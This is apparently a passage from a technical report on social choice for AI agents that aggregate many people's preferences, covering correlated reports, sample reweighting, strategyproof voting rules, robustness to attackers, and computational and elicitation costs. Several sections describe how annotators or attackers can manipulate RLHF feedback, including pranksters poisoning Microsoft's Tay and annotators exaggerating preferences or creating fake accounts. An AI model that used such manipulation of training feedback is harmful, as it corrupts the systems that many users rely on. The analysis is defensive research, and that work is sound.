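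Correlation between reports sometimes makes little difference. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) analyzed data from Chatbot Arena, where users rarely repeat a prompt, and found that allowing for correlation between judgments of the same prompt barely changed the uncertainty. This analysis didn't test for correlation between users who share a background.

Studies that treat the majority's answer as correct can't distinguish shared errors from shared interests. Members of a minority with its own tastes would disagree with the majority on the same items, so they would appear to make correlated mistakes. An agent that used these correlations to weight people's reports would discount the minority's reports because its members have similar tastes.

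### When people share interests

The earlier calculation of the best points for each position assumed that utilities are independent. Correlation between people doesn't change the expected totals if each person's ranking is still the only evidence about their own utilities.

Correlation does change the risk. In the running example, suppose all 51 members of the majority value B equally, at some *b* between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. B's expected total is still 74.5 against A's 51, but there is now a 4% chance that A is better, and a larger group with the same proportions wouldn't reduce it. Shared interests also make it easier to find out which option is better, because the agent can learn *b* for all 51 by measuring it for one of them with a standard gamble.

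The best points change when other people's rankings are evidence about someone's utilities. If a hotel has a quality that everyone appreciates, its popularity with others suggests that it is worth more to someone who ranks it second. The value of a second place then depends on how the others rank the hotel, so no fixed list of points is always best.

Correlation between options has a similar effect. Suppose A is a city hotel and B and C are similar beach hotels, and that 60 people rank A over B over C while 40 rank B over C over A. The Borda count picks B by 140 points to 120. Now suppose each person's utilities are normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.9 between B and C and none with A. On a scale where each person's last choice is worth 0 and their first is worth 1, B is worth only 0.24 on average to the 60 people who rank A first. B's expected total is then about 54, against 60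 for A, so A is the better choice. This differs from the problem of near-duplicate responses because the similarity between options is evidence about how much people care.

People's interests can also be linked because they care about each other. *Empathetic social choice on social networks* (2014) models people whose utility depends partly on their neighbours' satisfaction, and shows that maximising welfare then means giving people different weights. Suppose each of Nell's five friends gets 80% of their utility from their own satisfaction and 20% from Nell's. Nell's satisfaction then has a weight of 2 in the total, and each friend's has a weight of 0.8. Connections between people can therefore be a reason to count someone more, although many would object to giving popular people more weight.

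### Correcting an unrepresentative sample

Shared interests distort the result when some groups are more likely than others to be asked. Suppose 40% of a population ranks A over B over C and 60% ranks B over C over A, but 700 of the 1,000 people sampled have the first ranking. Majority rule and the Borda count both pick A from the sample, but both would pick B for the whole population.

If the agent knows the true shares, it can give each of the 700 a weight of 40/70, or 0.57, and each of the other 300 a weight of 60/30, or 2. Both rules then pick B. But the weighted sample is only as precise as a representative sample of about 700.

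In practice, the agent doesn't know how many people hold each ranking, so it has to use characteristics such as age or education. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) recommends identifying the characteristics that affect both people's willingness to annotate and their answers, collecting them from annotators, and weighting the annotators to match a census or a high-quality survey. Its method duplicates the answers of under-represented annotators in the training data. Without new annotations, this improved the calibration of a model that detects offensive language. The benefit for hate speech, which was rare in the data, was harder to assess.

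Reweighting assumes that, within each group the agent distinguishes, people who took part resemble those who didn't. If the only young people who volunteer are those with strong views, giving them more weight makes the sample match the population's ages but not its opinions. Reweighting can't help if nobody from a group took part. Distinguishing more groups makes the assumption more plausible but leaves fewer people in each. Five characteristics with four categories each produce 1,024 groups, more than the number of people in the example.

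Someone must also choose which population the annotators should represent. The developer of a medical chatbot could weight annotators to match the chatbot's current users, all patients, or everyone whose insurance premiums depend on its advice. Census data can't show which of these is right.

### Should a bloc count for less?

The best argument for one person, one vote is that people don't lose their stake in a decision by agreeing with others. If the agent applied the effective-number formula to the 60 vegetarians with a correlation of 0.1, they would count as about 9 people, and the agent would choose the steakhouse preferred by 40 diners whose preferences were unrelated. People would also gain influence by having unusual tastes, and whoever chose the measure of similarity could decide which groups to weaken.

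The best argument for discounting blocs is that equal votes can leave a minority with no influence, as when the same 51 people outvote the same 49 on every question. With a correlation of 0.1 inside each bloc, a bloc of 90 would count as 9.1 votes and a bloc of 10 as 5.3, so the smaller bloc would have 37% of the weight instead of 10%. Federations do something similar when they give small states more seats per person than large ones. Discounting also limits the damage if some apparent members of a bloc are fake identities.

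Permanent minorities are a serious concern, but discounting similar people's reports is a poor remedy. The formula doesn't depend on who lost earlier decisions, and it also reduces the weight of large groups that have always lost. Taking turns, or guaranteeing each group a minimum level of welfare, addresses the problem directly without penalizing people for agreeing.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators, which helps in deciding when discounting correlated reports is appropriate. Annotators can extend the designers' own judgment, provide evidence about some fact, or exercise authority as representatives of the public. Their expertise and the overlap between their reports matter when they provide evidence. When they exercise authority, the developer needs a representative group, and majority rule is a natural starting point. Coyne recommends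 splitting a task into parts and choosing the role that suits each one.

In the restaurant example, the agent could ask people separately whether Y's kitchen is dirty and how much they would mind if it were. It should treat 60 answers based on one review as roughly one piece of evidence about the kitchen, but count all 60 people's dislike of dirty kitchens. This is harder when people can't separate their beliefs from their wishes, or when the agent has only their rankings. The agent then has to judge why people agree, and if it mistakes a shared interest for a shared error, it will give too little weight to people with a real stake in the result.

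## Principals who misreport or attack

When 51 people rank A over B over C and 49 rank B over C over A, B wins the Borda count by 149 points to 102. But if 48 of A's 51 supporters falsely rank B last, B falls to 101 points and A wins.

B's supporters, who prefer C to A, can retaliate. If six of them move C above B, C rises from 97 points to 103 and wins, although all 100 people prefer B to C.

Some principals lie to get a result they like better, so a rule that never rewards lying would keep them honest. Such a rule may not deter an attacker who only wants to do damage, so against attackers the agent has to limit how much any one report can change the result.

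### Why random dictatorship keeps appearing

A rule is strategyproof if no principal can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Majority rule is strategyproof when there are two options. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that, with three or more options, a deterministic rule that can pick any of them is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, which always picks the same person's favourite. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen (2013) point out in *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting* that asking for utilities instead of rankings doesn't avoid this result.

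Lotteries allow a little more. Gibbard proved in 1977 that every strategyproof lottery rule based on rankings is a random mixture of rules that use only one person's ranking and rules that only ever choose between two fixed options. If we also require that an option everybody ranks first must win for certain, only random dictatorship remains, in which the agent draws a person with fixed probabilities and picks their favourite. A rule limited to two options fails this requirement when everybody's favourite is a third. A rule that uses one person's ranking must always pick that person's favourite, because everybody else might rank it first too and the rule ignores their rankings. Aanund Hylland showed in 1980 that the same result holds when people report full utilities.

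Wojtowicz and colleagues use an older result that helps explain this. A rule is strategyproof exactly when each person gets their favourite item from a menu that depends only on other people's reports. Under random dictatorship with 100 people, each person's menu lets them assign 1% of the probability to any option, so they choose their favourite. If a rule gave more weight to people who reported stronger feelings, the extra weight would be on everyone's menu, so everyone would report strong feelings to get it.

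### What honesty costs in welfare

With honest rankings, the best lotteries have a distortion of order √*m* for *m* options, whether utilities run from 0 to 1 or add up to 1. On the 0-to-1 scale, Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen prove that strategyproof rules based on rankings can't get distortion below order *m*^(2/3) in large groups. Their rule achieves order *m*^(3/4). It usually picks an option at random, but a quarter of the time it draws a person at random and picks at random from that person's √*m* favourites. They report that a later manuscript achieves order *m*^(2/3), which matches the lower bound.

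Their proof uses a profile like this one. Suppose there are 1,001 options, one of which is w. Each of 1,000 people loves a different option, cares about nothing else and ranks w last. Another 100 people each love ten options and like w almost as much, and no two of them love the same option. Then w has a total utility of about 100, and no other option has more than about 2.

A strategyproof rule can almost never pick w. If the rule uses one person's ranking and treats the options alike, it can't give w a better chance than any option that person ranks higher, because the person would gain by swapping the two in their reported ranking. Since the 100 people rank w eleventh, w has at most a 1 in 11 chance when the agent draws one of them and at most a 1 in 1,001 chance otherwise, which is less than 1% overall. A rule that chooses between two options drawn in advance does no better, because w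 is rarely one of the two. The expected total is below 3, although 100 was available.

If each person's utilities must add up to 1, requiring a strategyproof rule increases distortion much less. *Truthful and Near-Optimal Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization in Multi-Winner Elections* (Bhaskar, Dani and Ghosh, 2018) proves that the best strategyproof rules based on rankings have a distortion of order √(*m* log *m*). Even with a million options, the extra factor of √(log *m*) is less than 4. The paper uses the harmonic scores described earlier. Drawing an option in proportion to its harmonic score is the same as drawing a person at random, then drawing an option with a probability that decreases down that person's ranking, so nobody gains by misreporting. Making utilities add up to 1 matters because people who like many options then get less utility from each. In the example, w would be worth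 about 9 instead of 100.

Asking for utilities can help slightly if the rule may sometimes pick a bad option. Uriel Feige and Moshe Tennenholtz designed a rule for three options that draws a person at random and asks for their utility α for their middle option, on a scale from 0 to 1. It picks their favourite with probability (4 − α²)/6, their middle option with probability (1 + 2α)/6, and their least favourite otherwise. If the rule draws Tom, whose true utility for the decent hotel is 0.7, his expected utility is highest when he reports 0.7. He then has a 1.5% chance of getting the bad hotel, even if everybody agrees it is the worst.

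Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen show that mixing this rule with random dictatorship guarantees more than 66% of the best possible welfare when there are three options and many people. The best strategyproof rule based on rankings guarantees between 61.6% and 64.1%. They also prove that no strategyproof rule of any kind can guarantee 94%.

Payments can make honesty optimal for each person while the agent maximises total utility. Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanisms do this by charging people for the losses their reports impose on others. But they measure utility in money, so a rich person's whim outweighs a poor person's need if the rich person would pay more.

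### When a lie has a price

An agent can also infer preferences from what people do. The agent in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) does this for several people, then acts to maximise their total reward. Each person's demonstration is a kind of ballot, so Gibbard's theorem for lotteries applies.

Suppose an agent sets the heating to the average of the temperatures that three people chose when they controlled it themselves. Two like 18 degrees and the third likes 20, so honest choices give 18.7. If the third person chooses 24 instead, the average is 20, the temperature they prefer. Fickinger and colleagues show that people can manipulate a widely used family of learning methods in the same way, and that a computer can quickly find the most effective manipulation.

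But the third person has to sit in a room at 24 degrees. Fickinger and colleagues call a system "collegial" when people get enough of their reward from their own actions. Suppose rewards are whole numbers, the agent's action can give anyone a reward of at most *M*, and people weight the results of their own actions *w* times as heavily as the results of the agent's. People who act against their own preferences lose at least *w* and gain at most *M*, so honesty is best whenever *w* is above *M*.

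Weaker deterrents to lying also help. With three voters, three options and plurality voting, the share of possible preferences that give someone a reason to lie falls from 1/3 to 1/9 if people care as much about the direct result of their own choice as about the outcome of the vote.

This works for people doing their ordinary work, but not for annotators who compare responses they will never use. It also didn't protect Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that learned from users' messages. Pranksters lost nothing by sending racist messages, and within a day Tay was repeating them.

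### Annotators who exaggerate

Suppose Tom cares only about how useful a language model's responses are, and Nell only about how cautious they are. Response P scores 0.5 on both, while Q scores 0.75 on usefulness and 0 on caution. The totals are 1 for P and 0.75 for Q, so an agent that adds up their utilities picks P. If Tom pretends to dislike caution as much as he likes usefulness, P's reported total falls to 0.5, and Q wins. This example comes from *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025). The paper also shows that when one annotator can report a weight as large as everyone else's combined, that annotator can destroy nearly all the welfare by claiming to care enormously about a feature that matters to nobody.

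Annotators can gain influence without ever picking the response they like less. Wojtowicz and colleagues study RLHF in which annotators' answers follow the Bradley–Terry model and the trained system chooses between responses with the fitted probabilities. They prove that people always gain by answering as if their preferences were stronger than they are. Someone who would honestly pick x 60% of the time does better by picking it every time.

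This removes the information that noisy answers give about strength of preference. In the earlier case, honest but noisy answers favour B over A by 68% to 32%, but if the majority always pick A, A wins 51% of the comparisons. This is hardly lying, since each answer names the option the person prefers.

Strategyproof methods can also do very badly here in the worst case. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with *k* annotators, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/*k* of the best possible welfare. Suppose 100 people each have a different favourite, and all of them like the same second choice almost as much. That second choice is worth nearly 100 in total, but random dictatorship always picks somebody's favourite, which is worth about 1.

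### Medians and separate votes

To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem by assuming that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features, and that the developer can adjust the average amount of each feature independently of the others. Their method estimates each annotator's weights separately, takes the median weight for each feature, and trains the system to score well under those medians, with an allowance for estimation error. If the weights were known exactly, this would amount to a majority vote on each feature, deciding whether to have as much or as little of it as possible. Exaggerating would then achieve nothing, because a median depends only on which side of it each person falls.

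With *k* annotators, *n* comparisons from each, and *d* features, the most anyone can gain by misreporting shrinks in proportion to √(*d*/*n*), if the comparisons cover the features well. The bound on lost welfare is of order √(*d*/*k*) + *k*√(*d*/*n*). For the second term to be small, *n* must be much larger than *dk*². With 100 annotators and ten features, each annotator would have to make far more than 100,000 comparisons.

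The first term is also too optimistic. The proof assumes that the median approaches the average in large groups, which is true for symmetric distributions but not for skewed ones. If 51% of people give a feature a weight of 0.1 and 49% give it −1, the median is 0.1 and the average is −0.44. The system would then produce as much of the feature as possible, no matter how many annotators there were. The assumption of independent features is doubtful too, since making a response more cautious often makes it less useful.

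In an August 2026 paper, Wojtowicz and colleagues set aside estimation and ask how to combine reported weights. They treat a system's work as a series of choices between two responses, and assume that each person's utilities add up across those choices. Voting separately on each choice is then strategyproof, provided more support never hurts a response. This is compatible with the impossibility theorems because each vote has only two options.

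Random dictatorship is a special case, in which each response's probability equals its share of support. A single model can give everyone the same expected welfare as random dictatorship, either exactly or as closely as the developer likes, so there is no need to train one model per person. In the worst case, the loss of welfare is unlimited, because a small group may care enormously about something that everyone else mildly opposes. The losses on real data were smaller:

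| Choices in the data | Welfare lost by random dictatorship | Average majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Who should get a kidney | 15.7% | 66 points |
| Language model responses | 26.0% | 60 points |
| Where to send donated food | 31.0% | 52 points |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 41 points |

The loss is smaller when people agree more. These figures compare random dictatorship with the highest total fitted utility, so they depend on treating equally consistent answers as equally strong preferences.

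### How much damage a few ballots can do

Suppose every ballot gives every option a score from 0 to 1, and an attacker replaces a fraction ε of the ballots. Each option's average score changes by at most ε. If the agent picks the option with the highest average after the attack, that option's true average may be up to ε lower than it appears, and the best option's true average may be up to ε higher. The agent's choice is therefore at most 2ε worse than the best option in true average score, or 0.02 if the attacker controls 1% of the ballots.

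This limit applies to scores, which may not be utilities. In the running example, if first, second and third places earn 1, 0.5 and 0, B averages 0.745 and A averages 0.51. An attacker who replaces 12 of the minority's ballots with ones ranking A first, C second and B third raises A to 0.63 and lowers B to 0.625, so A wins. The loss in true score is 0.235, just within the limit of 0.24. But if the majority like B nearly as much as A, B's average utility is close to 1 and A's is 0.51, so the loss in average utility is about 0.49. The limit also fails if some people have more at stake than a 0-to-1 scale can show.

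Under random dictatorship, one attacker among 100 people has a 1% chance of imposing any option, including one that everybody else would consider a disaster. The agent should remove any such options before it randomly picks whose ranking to follow.

### Options that few people have judged

The 2ε limit assumes that everyone scores every option. A video site or a language model has too many options for that, and an attacker can target one that no honest person has rated. In *Robust Sparse Voting*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) look for rules that let each person change an option's score by at most a chosen amount *L*, so that *F* attackers can change it by at most *F* × *L*.

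Neither the average nor the median passes this test. A median usually resists extreme scores, but it offers no protection when the attackers are the only raters, and it can jump when opinion is evenly divided. The paper therefore proposes a regularised median, which chooses the score *z* that minimises

*z*²/(2*L*) + the sum of the distances from *z* to people's scores

The first term pulls the result towards a neutral score of 0, and each rater can pull it at most *L* away. Here is how the three methods compare with *L* = 0.1:

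| Scores received | Average | Median | Regularised median |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attacker gives 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Three honest people give 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Twenty honest people give 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 51 people give 1 and 50 give 0 | 0.505 | 1 | 0.1 |
| The same, plus two attackers who give 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0 |

People also use scales differently. Someone who has rated only good films may give one of them the lowest mark. The paper's full algorithm, Mehestan, first rescales each person's scores to run from 0 to 1. It then puts everyone on a common scale by comparing people who have rated some of the same options. Each step limits any one person's influence, because an attacker could otherwise distort other people's scales. Finally, it takes the regularised median for each option.

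Suppose everyone has the same underlying preferences, and any two people share at least one pair of options that both have rated and neither has scored as tied. Mehestan is then guaranteed to recover the shared preferences if each option has more than 8*r*²/*L* raters, where *r* is the largest difference in true score between options divided by the smallest. For four options with true scores of −2, −1, 1 and 2, *r* is 4, so with *L* = 0.1 the guarantee requires more than 1,280 raters per option, and halving *L* doubles that number.

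In simulations with only 150 honest voters and 300 options, setting *L* to 0.1 improved accuracy when there were attackers and reduced it only slightly when there were none. But the honest voters differed only in how they used the scale, so the simulations don't test how well the method handles real disagreement. Allouah and colleagues conjecture that no rule with this kind of limit can always recover a preference that only a majority shares.

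### Fake identities

Limits on each person's influence work only if the agent can count people. Allouah and colleagues cite a report that Facebook removed 15 billion fake accounts in two years. If one attacker opens 1,000 accounts, a limit of *L* per account lets the attacker cause a change of up to 1,000 × *L*. Random dictatorship is no safer, because someone who adds 100 fake accounts to a group of 100 real people gets to choose more than half the time.

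A better voting rule can't solve the problem of fake accounts, because a rule that is immune to them can't favour the more popular of two options. Suppose the options are x and y, accounts are free, and nobody can ever gain by voting more than once. Then extra votes for an option that already has a supporter can never raise its chance of winning. Start with 99 votes for x and one for y. Adding 98 votes for y can't raise y's chance, so it can't lower x's. Each option now has 99 votes. Removing 98 of x's votes can't lower x's chance either, because adding them back can't raise it. So x is at least as likely to win with one vote against 99 as with 99 votes against one.

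The agent has to verify identities or make extra accounts hard to obtain. Giving less weight to accounts that answer alike would catch only careless attackers, because an attacker could vary the answers between accounts.

### Strong preferences look like exaggeration

Any limit on individual influence also limits people who sincerely care a lot. In an earlier example, a tenth of the population gain 1.0 from x rather than y, and everyone else loses 0.044. On average, x is better by 0.06. If the agent caps each person's gain or loss at 0.1, the average becomes −0.03 and y wins. The median also favours y, and random dictatorship picks y 90% of the time.

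For x to win, the limit must be above 0.396, nine times what each member of the majority has at stake. But then any tenth of the population could impose a choice on a mildly opposed majority by pretending to care that much. The agent couldn't prevent this without also failing to protect a sincere minority, because the two groups' reports would be identical.

Guaranteeing everyone a minimum level of welfare has the same problem. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to maximise total welfare while keeping every person above a chosen floor, by giving extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below it. On the data about language model responses, the floor removed the worst losses but lowered average welfare. However, if the agent has only people's own reports to rely on, people can get the extra weight by claiming to be near the floor.

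To tell the two groups apart, the agent needs evidence that is hard to fake. A medical record can show that someone has a severe allergy, and a person who gives up something valuable to get x probably wants it. The agent can raise the limit for people with such evidence and keep it low for everyone else. Without such evidence, the agent has to decide whether ignoring a desperate minority would be worse than obeying a dishonest one, which depends on how common each is and how much harm each mistake would do.

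## What the rules cost to compute and to learn

Even when everyone reports honestly, an agent can use a rule only if it can collect the reports the rule requires and compute the result. Most of the rules described so far require little computation, but collecting the reports is usually more of a burden because it takes people's time.

### Counting and linear programs

With 1,000 people and 100 options, the Borda count adds up 100,000 numbers. Copeland's rule checks 4,950 pairs of options in each ranking, or about five million comparisons in all. A laptop can do either in about a second.

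Finding a maximal lottery means solving a linear program whose unknowns are the options' probabilities. For each option, one constraint requires that the lottery's expected margin against it not be negative. Standard software solves this almost instantly for 100 options. Finding the lottery with the lowest worst-case ratio for a profile takes a much larger program, because the agent has to consider every extreme case for every person and every rival option. That could mean ten million constraints here, although people with identical rankings can share them. *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (2026) addresses the separate problem of finding a rule's exact distortion over all profiles. Most earlier results give only a growth rate, such as √*m*.

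### Kemeny's rule

Kemeny's rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest of people's pairwise preferences, is much harder to compute. Part of its appeal is Young's result that if there is a true ranking, and each comparison is independently right with the same probability above one half, the Kemeny ranking is the most likely to be true. But John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proved in 1989 that finding it is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method works for every set of rankings.

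The difficulty comes from cycles. If the majorities form no cycle, the agent follows them. Otherwise it has to overrule at least one majority in every cycle, and it can't resolve each cycle separately because one pair of options can belong to many cycles. Trying every ranking is impractical, because 20 options have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders. A better method finds the best order for small sets of options first, then uses those orders to solve larger sets. The best order for a set is the best order for all but one of its options, followed by the remaining option, so the agent only has to store one order per set. For 20 options this takes about ten million steps, and each further option more than doubles the work.

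An agent can settle for an approximation to the Kemeny ranking, and the simplest is the ranking of one person drawn at random. On average, it contradicts at most twice as many preferences as the Kemeny ranking does. If we measure the distance between two rankings by the number of pairs they order differently, the distance between Tom's ranking and Nell's is at most the distance from Tom's to the Kemeny ranking plus the distance from there to Nell's. Averaging over every choice of Tom and Nell gives the factor of two. Claire Kenyon-Mathieu and Warren Schudy showed in 2007 that an efficient method can get within any chosen percentage of the minimum number of contradicted preferences, though its running time rises steeply as the percentage shrinks.

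Even a close approximation to Kemeny's rule can pick the wrong winner. In the running example, 51 people rank A over B over C and 49 rank B over C over A. The Kemeny ranking, A over B over C, contradicts 98 pairwise preferences, while B over A over C contradicts 100. A method guaranteed only to come within 3% of the minimum could therefore return the second ranking. An agent that chose Kemeny's rule because it respects majorities would then rank B first, even though 51 of the 100 people prefer A to B.

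### Why hard-to-find lies are weak protection

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick also suggested that computational difficulty could be useful, because people might not bother to look for a lie that benefits them if finding one is NP-hard. Bartholdi and James Orlin proved in 1991 that finding one is NP-hard under instant runoff.

NP-hardness describes only the hardest cases as the number of options grows. With three options there are only six possible rankings, so anyone who knows how the others will vote can try them all. Under the Borda count, finding a useful lie is easy even with many options. To help an option win, a person ranks it first and then ranks its rivals from the fewest points to the most, based on everyone else's votes.

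A liar can also benefit from a method that works only sometimes. Ehud Friedgut, Gil Kalai and Noam Nisan studied voting rules that choose among three options, treat the options alike and aren't close to a dictatorship. They proved in 2008 that if everyone's rankings are random, somebody can gain by submitting another random ranking. The probability of this falls no faster than 1/*n* as the number of people *n* grows. Uncertainty about how others will vote is probably what stops most people from manipulating a vote, and it protects simple rules as well as complicated ones.

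### What a few direct questions are worth

If the agent already has everyone's rankings, it can improve on them by asking people for their utilities for a few options. *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2019) began the study of how much each question helps. In the simplest method, the agent asks each person about their top λ options, counts every other utility as zero, and picks the option with the highest total. The distortion is then at most

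1 + (*m* − 1)/λ

for *m* options. To see why, suppose the best option is outside someone's top λ. It is worth no more to that person than the average of those λ options. The utility that the agent has missed is therefore at most 1/λ of everything it recorded for the other *m* − 1 options, none of which has a higher recorded total than the winner.

In *Every Bit Helps*, Ebadian and Shah (2025) choose the questions more carefully. Suppose there are 10,000 options and the agent can ask each person two questions. It first asks each person what their favourite option is worth to them, and weights people by their answers. It then picks a committee of 100 options such that, for any option outside the committee, the people who prefer it to all 100 have only a small share of the total weight. Next, it asks each person what their favourite option on the committee is worth to them. To score an option,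 the agent credits each person with the highest value they gave to anything they rank at or below it.

As with the Stable Lottery Rule, the people who prefer the best option to the whole committee have too little weight to change the total much. Everyone else has told the agent the value of an option they like at least as much as the best one. With more questions, the agent repeats the process with smaller committees. For any fixed λ, the distortion is of order *m*^(1/λ), and no deterministic method can do better when there are at least as many people as options.

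| What the agent learns from each person | Order of distortion | With *m* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking only, utilities adding up to 1, single option | *m*² | 100,000,000 |
| Ranking only, utilities adding up to 1, lottery | √*m* | 100 |
| Ranking and one utility | *m* | 10,000 |
| Ranking and two utilities | √*m* | 100 |
| Ranking and three utilities | *m*^(1/3) | 22 |
| Ranking and four utilities | *m*^(1/4) | 10 |

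These figures leave out constants, which can be large. A committee that represents everyone perfectly doesn't always exist, and the best approximation Ebadian and Shah can use is weaker by a factor of about 32. This raises the bound for two questions from 100 to about 3,300. Asking about everyone's top two options gives a bound of 5,000, so the guaranteed improvement is modest.

Nobody knows how many questions per person are needed to keep distortion below a fixed number regardless of the number of options, *m*. *Beyond the worst case* (Caragiannis and Fehrs, 2023) proved that it takes at least order log *m*, and Amanatidis and colleagues showed that order (log *m*)² is enough. They also showed that if each answer is within a constant factor of the truth, only the constants in the bounds get worse.

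The bounds in the last four rows don't require utilities to add up to 1, but they still depend on a comparison between people. If Tom says that his favourite is worth 10 and Nell says that hers is worth 5, the agent assumes that Tom has twice as much at stake. An agent can't learn from gambles whether that is true, so if it relies on them it has to use the 0-to-1 scale instead.

### Shorter ballots

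A full ranking of 10,000 options carries about 118,000 bits of information, but it guarantees a distortion of only order √*m*, even with lotteries. Mandal, Procaccia and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Thrifty Voting by Any Means Necessary*, therefore proposed designing the ballot together with the rule that counts it. A year later, Mandal, Shah and Woodruff, in *Optimal Communication-Distortion Tradeoff in Voting*, found how many bits each person must send to achieve a distortion of *d*. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the answer is

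*m*/*d* for a fixed question, or *m*/*d*³ for a randomly chosen one.

With 10,000 options and a target of *d* = 10, that is 1,000 bits or 10 bits. Rankings are wasteful because they mostly record the order of options the person hardly cares about. A good fixed ballot asks only for rough utilities for a person's top few options.

These results assume that utilities add up to 1 and that everyone answers the same question. If the agent can vary the question, one bit per person can be enough in a large group. Bhaskar, Dani and Ghosh studied questions of the form "Is this option worth more than *r* to you?". If *r* is a random number between 0 and 1, the chance of a yes equals the person's utility, so the share of people who say yes estimates the average utility.

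The agent can put this as a standard gamble. In the running example, it could ask each of the 51 people in the majority to choose between B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability *r* and C otherwise, with *r* drawn at random for each person. If B is worth 0.5 to them on average, the 51 answers would estimate that value with a standard error of 0.07. That is easily accurate enough, because B is the better choice whenever the value is above 0.04 on the 0-to-1 scale. Measuring each person's utilities this way takes many questions per person, but measuring the average takes only one.

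When utilities come from distances, the agent can save effort by asking people questions over several rounds. Plurality Veto guarantees a metric distortion of at most 3 and needs only two short messages from each person, a favourite and a veto. But each person has to see the earlier vetoes before casting their own, so 10,000 people need about 10,000 rounds. *Tree Plurality Veto* (Chen, Cheng and Wang, 2026) groups people by their favourite option, combines the groups in stages, and holds a small election among the groups' winners at each stage. Each stage adds at most 2 to the distortion. With 10,000 people and 10,000 options, three rounds guarantee a distortion of at most 5, and each person ranks two lists of up to 100 options. Five rounds guarantee a distortion of at most 9, and each person ranks four lists of up to ten options.

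Pairwise questions are a poor substitute here. *Metric Distortion with Elicited Pairwise Comparisons* shows that if each person answers *t* of them, the best achievable metric distortion is of order *m*/*t*, even if the agent chooses each question based on earlier answers.

### How many comparisons a near-maximal lottery takes

Developers of language models mostly collect pairwise comparisons, so they need to know how many are enough. Brodkey and colleagues give a bound for their groupwise method, which learns from one comparison per person. Let the error be the largest expected margin that any other lottery has over the learned one. A maximal lottery has an error of zero. For a single group and *T* comparisons, the error is very likely to be at most

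8√(*RH*/*T*) + 8*RH*/*T*

where *H* grows only slowly with the number of options and the confidence required. *R* depends on how the developer picks the pairs. If they are random, which Brodkey and colleagues call passive sampling, *R* is the number of possible pairs, *m*(*m* − 1)/2. In active sampling, the developer draws one response from the current lottery and the other at random from the rest, and *R* is only *m* − 1.

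Active sampling helps because the method only has to identify which options beat the current lottery. If that lottery nearly always picks x, the useful comparisons are between x and the other options. With 100 options, those are 2% of all pairs, so a developer who picks pairs at random wastes most of the answers.

Suppose there are ten options and the developer wants 95% confidence that no lottery beats the learned one in more than 55% of comparisons, which is an error of 0.1. The formula gives about 470,000 comparisons with active sampling and 2.4 million with passive sampling. With *m* options, passive sampling takes roughly *m*/2 times as many comparisons as active sampling, so with 100 options it would take about 50 times as many. Halving the error takes about four times as many comparisons. At β = 5, an error of 0.1 can lower average utility by up to 0.04, in addition to the loss by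 a factor of up to 2.53 that more data can't remove.

These are upper bounds, and much less data may be enough. Each training run in the coffee study used about 3,000 comparisons. With that many, the formula guarantees only that the error for the population as a whole is at most about 0.85, where the largest possible error is 1, but the method still worked well. Active sampling had only a small advantage with only four coffees. At β = 4, average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.093 with active sampling and 1.105 with passive sampling.

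A practical drawback of active sampling is that the developer has to collect answers during training and can't rely on an old data set. Under either method, giving a small group the same guarantee as the whole population takes more comparisons. If the group makes up 5% of users, the developer needs about 20 times as many overall, because only the group's own members' answers count.

### When the options are policies

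An agent that acts over many steps chooses between policies, each of which specifies what to do in every situation. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) gives an example with five warehouses, each of which can be normal, at risk or in trouble. The agent can inspect one warehouse at a time or do nothing. That makes 243 situations with six possible actions in each, and about 10¹⁸⁹ policies even if the agent never randomises. That is too many for anyone to rank, or for a computer to count Borda points one policy at a time.

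Alamdari and colleagues describe each policy by how often it leads the agent to take each action in each situation. In the example, this is a list of 1,458 frequencies that add up to 1. The possible lists form a solid with flat faces, called the occupancy polytope. A person's expected reward is a weighted sum of the frequencies, so the policies that give them less than a certain reward all lie on one side of a flat cut through the polytope. The agent measures the share of the polytope's volume occupied by policies that a person ranks below a given one, instead of counting those policies. Doubling someone's rewards or adding a constant doesn't change this share, so the agent doesn't need to put people's rewards on a common scale.

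Suppose an assistant picks one of three restaurants each week for three flatmates, and each flatmate dislikes a different one. A policy is a division of the weeks between the restaurants, and the possible divisions form a triangle. If each restaurant gets a third of the weeks, each flatmate prefers that policy to the 4/9 of the triangle where the restaurant they dislike gets more than a third. No policy raises that fraction above 4/9 for all three flatmates, because some restaurant always gets at least a third of the weeks.

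Alamdari and colleagues prove that, however many people there are, some policy is always preferred by everyone to at least 1/e, or about 37%, of the policy polytope's volume. The polytope's centre of gravity is one such policy, but it doesn't depend on what people want, so they look for the policy that gets everyone the highest possible share. The agent guesses a share, estimates from volumes how much reward each person needs to reach it, and uses a linear program to check whether some policy gives everyone that much. It raises the guess if such a policy exists and lowers it if not.

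Another tractable method lets any fraction of the people veto the same fraction of the policies. With *n* people, each in turn removes the 1/*n* of the policies, measured by volume, that they like least, and the agent picks from what remains. In both methods the agent makes the final pick by maximising total reward, so the choice still depends on the scales of people's rewards, which the methods were meant to avoid.

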